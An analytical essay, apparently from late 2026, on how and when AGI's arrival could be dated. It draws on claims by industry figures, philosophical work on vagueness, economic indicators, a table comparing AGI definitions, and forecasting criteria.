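Brockman was as vague about the date of AGI as about its definition. At the briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, he imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI began. "I think it's going to be about this time," he said, according to Information Age, and he thought the answer might be Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected AI to cross most people's threshold somewhere among three models: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He also admitted that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, and that this hadn't happened.

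Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history rather than a test result. The first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most features of today's phones, and Astra might begin an era in the same way. But a prediction about what people will say later can come true for reasons that have little to do with the system's ability. If people in 2028 say AGI began with Astra, they may be remembering the slogan from its launch. They might just as easily name ChatGPT because it was the first such system they used.

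Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra's training and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official account never used the term. On the day of Huang's post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution.

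Huang gave no definition this time. In March he had said AGI had already arrived, using the criterion of an agent that builds a billion-dollar business. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two such declarations before September. If either was right, AGI didn't arrive with Astra.

Information Age reports that Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch, though 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that he only came close to using the second phrase. Even so, Siegler (2026) noticed in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Altman and Brockman were both already describing the moment as if from the future, but doubts that there will be a single moment to look back on.

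A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. These tests range from Turing's imitation game to the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where a machine has to solve whatever problem an examiner can build from the objects in a room. The paper found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed ones. For the imitation game, it had results only from earlier GPT models. To date AGI by one of these tests, researchers would need results for each successive model, and they often have none even for the model in dispute.

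### Earlier dates

The economist Tyler Cowen had named a date for AGI's arrival long before Astra. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he told readers to ask the model lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He compared AGI to pornography, in that people know it when they see it.

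Gary Marcus called Cowen's argument "half-assed" in his reply, *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen said he didn't mind if others refused to call o3 AGI. He granted that simple questions could trick it, but insisted that it easily beat people on a vast array of topics. Around the same time, o3 solved only about 3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Cowen's test compares a model with the reader's own expectations, so people with different expectations will get different dates from it without any of them being mistaken.

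The investor Marc Andreessen dates the arrival of AGI to early 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, he thinks that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 all reached it at about the same time. He said that 99% of the time, their answers were better than those of almost any expert he could ask. That is evidence of the quality of their answers more than of their ability to finish a job.

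Forrester, a consultancy, at least published its definition 13 months before declaring that Astra met it. But its first stage of AGI only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would call such a system a good narrow assistant.

### Abilities that arrive at different times

AGI's arrival is hard to date partly because AI systems don't reach the human level in everything at once. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, models had most of the points for general knowledge by 2023 and full marks in mathematics by 2025, but still none for storing new memories.

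Suppose that AI reaches the human level in ten abilities in these years: 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035. If AGI requires most of the ten, it arrives in 2026, with the sixth ability. If it requires all ten, it arrives in 2035. People who agree on all the facts could therefore give dates nine years apart because they define AGI differently.

The order in which the abilities arrive also matters less than it seems, because one system has to have them all at once. A new model can lose an ability its predecessor had. And if one company's model has the best memory while another's is the best at planning, all ten abilities could exist without any one system having them all.

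### The heap paradox

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may not be able to agree on the day it arrived. Philosophers have studied this problem since ancient Greece, in a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it one. Repeating the second step often enough implies that a million grains aren't a heap either, which is absurd.

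The same argument works for AI. GPT-2 wasn't AGI, and if a model isn't AGI, a version that answers one more question in a million correctly isn't AGI either. It follows that no series of such small improvements could ever produce AGI. The second premise must be false at some step, but it is hard to say which.

Philosophers have three well-known answers, and each implies something different about the date of AGI:

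- Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but we can't know it. AGI would then have an exact date that nobody could ever find out.
- Kit Fine developed the view that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings. A statement is true if it holds under all of them, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. It could then be true that AGI arrived at some point in a given decade, but not true of any particular day in it.
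- Others hold that truth comes in degrees. If each step in the argument is slightly less than fully true, by an amount ε, then n steps guarantee only a truth of 1 − nε. With a million steps and an ε of one millionth, nothing is left.

Brockman talked as if he held the third view when he said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", as R&D World reported. But he didn't say whether the percentage measured how far AI had come, how sure he was, or what share of his criteria it met.

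The heap paradox probably matters less for AI than for sand, because companies release models in large steps. If one model clearly fell short of a definition of AGI and the next clearly met it, the second model's release would be a good date for AGI's arrival. Training is more gradual, but few people would insist on knowing the exact hour during training when the model first met the definition.

Vagueness also can't explain the largest disagreements, though it might make a date uncertain by months or a few years. Cowen says AGI arrived in April 2025 and Marcus says it hasn't arrived yet, mainly because they use different standards. They would still disagree if each standard were perfectly precise.

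*agi considered harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares dating AGI to asking when machines outperformed humans at mechanical tasks, a question it calls meaningless. It predicts that AI will eventually be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, but adds that "we may not even notice the day it is true". The comparison is useful, though "meaningless" seems too strong. Historians can say roughly when steam engines replaced horses at pumping out mines, and they could do the same for many other mechanical tasks. But they can't combine those dates into one without deciding which tasks count.

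### Abilities discovered late

A model may be able to do something for months before anyone finds out. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 arithmetic problems with the words "Let's think step by step" added, and its accuracy on one set rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model hadn't changed, so it had already been able to solve most of these problems with the right prompt.

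Changes to the harness have had similar effects on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another. Even developers' instructions can hide what a model can do. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing guides teaching its models how to do things at the company, and that many of them now make Astra perform worse.

Outsiders also learn about models late. Brockman says GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. If a model like that were AGI, we could date its arrival to the end of training, the release or the first convincing test. If AGI is defined by ability, the end of training seems the right choice, since nothing afterwards changes what the model could do with suitable prompts. A definition based on work done in the economy would give a later date.

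Benchmarks are of limited help in dating AGI's arrival. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the benchmark can't show which one passed a higher threshold. Developers then have to build a harder test, and by the time it exists, the model that first passed the threshold may be out of use.

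### Would the economy show it?

Some people expect AGI's arrival to be obvious from its economic effects. If machines could do most of the work people do, growth should rise so sharply that historians could date AGI's arrival from a graph. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts this. According to 吴's summary, he predicts that AGI will blend smoothly into existing growth, with no identifiable turning point even in hindsight. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy cited computers and mobile phones as technologies that had large effects without producing a visible break in GDP growth.

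Simple statistics support him if the effect is modest. Suppose growth varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points around its average, and AI raises that average by half a point. After n years, the uncertainty in the new average is about 1.5 ÷ √n. For half a point to be twice that uncertainty, we would need:

n = (2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 36 years

Half a point is also roughly what most groups expect AI to add, from the general public to AI researchers, according to a survey that the economist Basil Halperin described to Roytburg. An effect of 8 points would be obvious within a year or so. Karpathy's argument therefore depends on AI spreading slowly, as earlier technologies did. It could fail if AI systems start doing most of the research and building that growth depends on.

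Markets might react before growth does. In September they reacted to Huang's announcement without much conviction. On the first day of trading after it, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that shares are a poor guide because they reflect too many things at once, and that real interest rates, which exclude inflation, are a better one. A standard equation in economics explains why:

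r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in spending per person, ρ is how much people prefer to spend now instead of later, and θ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by one point, which is Halperin's rule of thumb.

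Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of this to spending on data centres. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests the releases disappointed investors. Investors may also have bought safe bonds because they were worried about the models.

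Interest rates reflect what investors expect, so they might rise years before AGI exists, or stay low afterwards because investors think law and habit will slow its use. When Cowen declared in 2025 that AGI had arrived, he also predicted that share prices wouldn't move much and that people would take a long time to learn to use it well.

### What hindsight can settle

AGI is hard to date partly because some of the relevant events have exact dates that nobody knows, such as the death of a sailor who never returned, and partly because others have no exact date, such as the start of someone's old age. Hindsight helps mostly with the first difficulty.

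If Astra's developer keeps the model's weights, researchers in 2035 could run new tests on it. These tests would have an advantage over those of 2026, because questions written in 2035 can't have been in Astra's training data. Researchers could also use better prompts and harnesses and find abilities that everyone missed in 2026, though they would still have to decide how much of the result to credit to the harness. If the developer had deleted the weights, they would have only the scores from 2026.

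Slow economic effects can also become clear in hindsight, although Karpathy expects no turning point to be visible even then. But later evidence can't settle whether AGI should include physical work, or how many errors it may make and still qualify, because the answers depend on how we choose to define the term.

The date of the first aeroplane flight is disputed, although 吴 uses the Wright brothers' flight as an example of an event with a clear moment, in contrast to AGI. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont with the first proper aeroplane flight, in 1906, because his machine took off on its own wheels, while the Wrights' 1903 machine ran along a rail. Historians know what both machines did, so new documents wouldn't end the dispute, which is about what should count as flying.

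People can still agree on a date for something vague if they trust someone to choose it. In the United States, a committee of economists decides when recessions begin, with a recession loosely defined as a significant decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months. On 1 December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. Most people accept its dates, even though an economy's decline has no natural first day. AI has no such committee, and companies, investors and critics would probably not accept the same one.

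### A date for each definition

Without an agreed definition of AGI, we can only date its arrival separately under each definition. In the table, "inferred" marks a date or condition that follows from the evidence but that the people who proposed the definition haven't stated.

| Definition | What would date its arrival | Earliest defensible date | Does the evidence show a system meeting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
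| Broad competence at information tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | The first model that can make a decent attempt at nearly any such task | 2023 | Yes, if "competent" allows frequent mistakes |
| Google DeepMind's Level 1, "Emerging" | The first general system at least equal to an unskilled person on most tasks | September 2023, or earlier | Yes, in Morris and colleagues' judgement |
| Google DeepMind's Level 2, "Competent" | The first to match the median skilled adult on most tasks | None so far | Not shown, and there is no agreed list of tasks |
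| "I know it when I see it" (Cowen) | An observer's impression | 16 April 2025 | Yes for Cowen, but nobody else can check it |
| Adequate conversation and expert-level results (Chen and colleagues) | The first model with both | July 2025, when models first reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad (inferred) | Largely, though exam results may overstate wider ability |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | The point when nobody can devise a task that is easy for people but hard for AI | None so far; 3 September 2026 for small grid games (inferred) | Only for the games |
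| Matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The first score of 100% | None so far | No, GPT-5 scored 57% and newer models have no published score |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Independent tests covering more than half of paid work (inferred) | None so far | No |
| Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers (surveys of researchers) | The last task at which people are better or cheaper | None so far | No |
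| Building and running a billion-dollar business (Huang) | The business reaching that value | None so far | No known case |
| Original discovery (Hassabis) | A model trained only on knowledge up to 1910 working out general relativity | None so far | No known case |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | A threshold, which the equation doesn't include | Impossible without one | The question doesn't arise |

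Most of the definitions that already have a date rely on someone's judgement that a model is good enough. Most of those that require a result anyone could check have no date, partly because too little testing has been done. To help test Astra against the charter's definition, OpenAI could at least have published the model's GDPval score, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no such score in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document.

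The 3 September date for grid games is when ARC Prize published its results. Astra could presumably play the games as soon as OpenAI finished training it, but that date isn't public.

### How forecasters force an answer

Forecasters can't leave the question open, because they need to know who was right. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has two well-known questions about AGI with different rules. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

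- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a competition that no longer runs;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
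- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. It must also answer multiple-choice questions in many academic fields, write programs as difficult as those set in job interviews, and direct a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions.

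The first question could give a date that many people would find far too late. By September 2026, models had passed Turing tests, excelled at school mathematics and learned unfamiliar games. But a model trained on most of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the SAT condition however good it is at mathematics. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system, and companies have little reason to test theirs on an old Atari game. Other people would find the date too early whenever it came, since a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down a job.

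The robot could have the same effect on the second question. Someone who defines AGI by mental tasks would have to wait for a machine with good enough hands before the question resolved. The question also asks when developers will build, test and publicly announce such a system, so a company that kept its system secret for a year would delay the date by a year. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus's criteria have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. This is a large change, but it can't show whether the criteria describe what people mean by AGI.

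Forecasters could also use a panel of experts instead of a list of tests. Suppose an organiser asks the panel when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. The median expert sees an 80% chance that they will agree before 2100, and the median date is 2050 if they do.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so it isn't the experts' best guess for AGI. Combining the two figures gives only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of agreement by 2050. This estimate is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

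A panel can consider evidence that nobody anticipated, such as a model that passes every test but turns out to be useless at work. However, the date it gives is the day most of its members became convinced. They might take years to accept a system that already met the definition, or a spectacular demonstration might convince them too soon. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 49% agreed for a decade, there would be no date until a few more changed their minds. Each forecaster also has to predict both what colleagues will believe and what AI will be able to do.

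### Claims since October 2026

The claims have continued with newer models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. By AGI he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He gave the model several large projects. It planned a business after screening 22 ideas, and it wrote a research paper on whether cheaper company registration leads to more companies.

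The remaining problems were mostly with judgement. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It also didn't register its plan publicly before starting, though Mollick had asked it to. When he had it recreate a famous literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless. He found it hard to tell whether such results came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own unclear instructions. That difficulty may also make it hard to notice when the last of these weaknesses disappears.

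In November, some people went straight to talking about superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who had worked on the Euler equations, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declared that AI had clearly crossed "the threshold", but noted that human researchers still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

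Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Yann LeCun replied that there still wasn't a car that could drive itself everywhere without human help. LeCun's example counts against Musk only if superintelligence includes physical skills. But even a remarkable mathematical proof is far from showing that a system surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Musk didn't say which model he meant. If he was right, AI must already have passed the human level, but he didn't say when.
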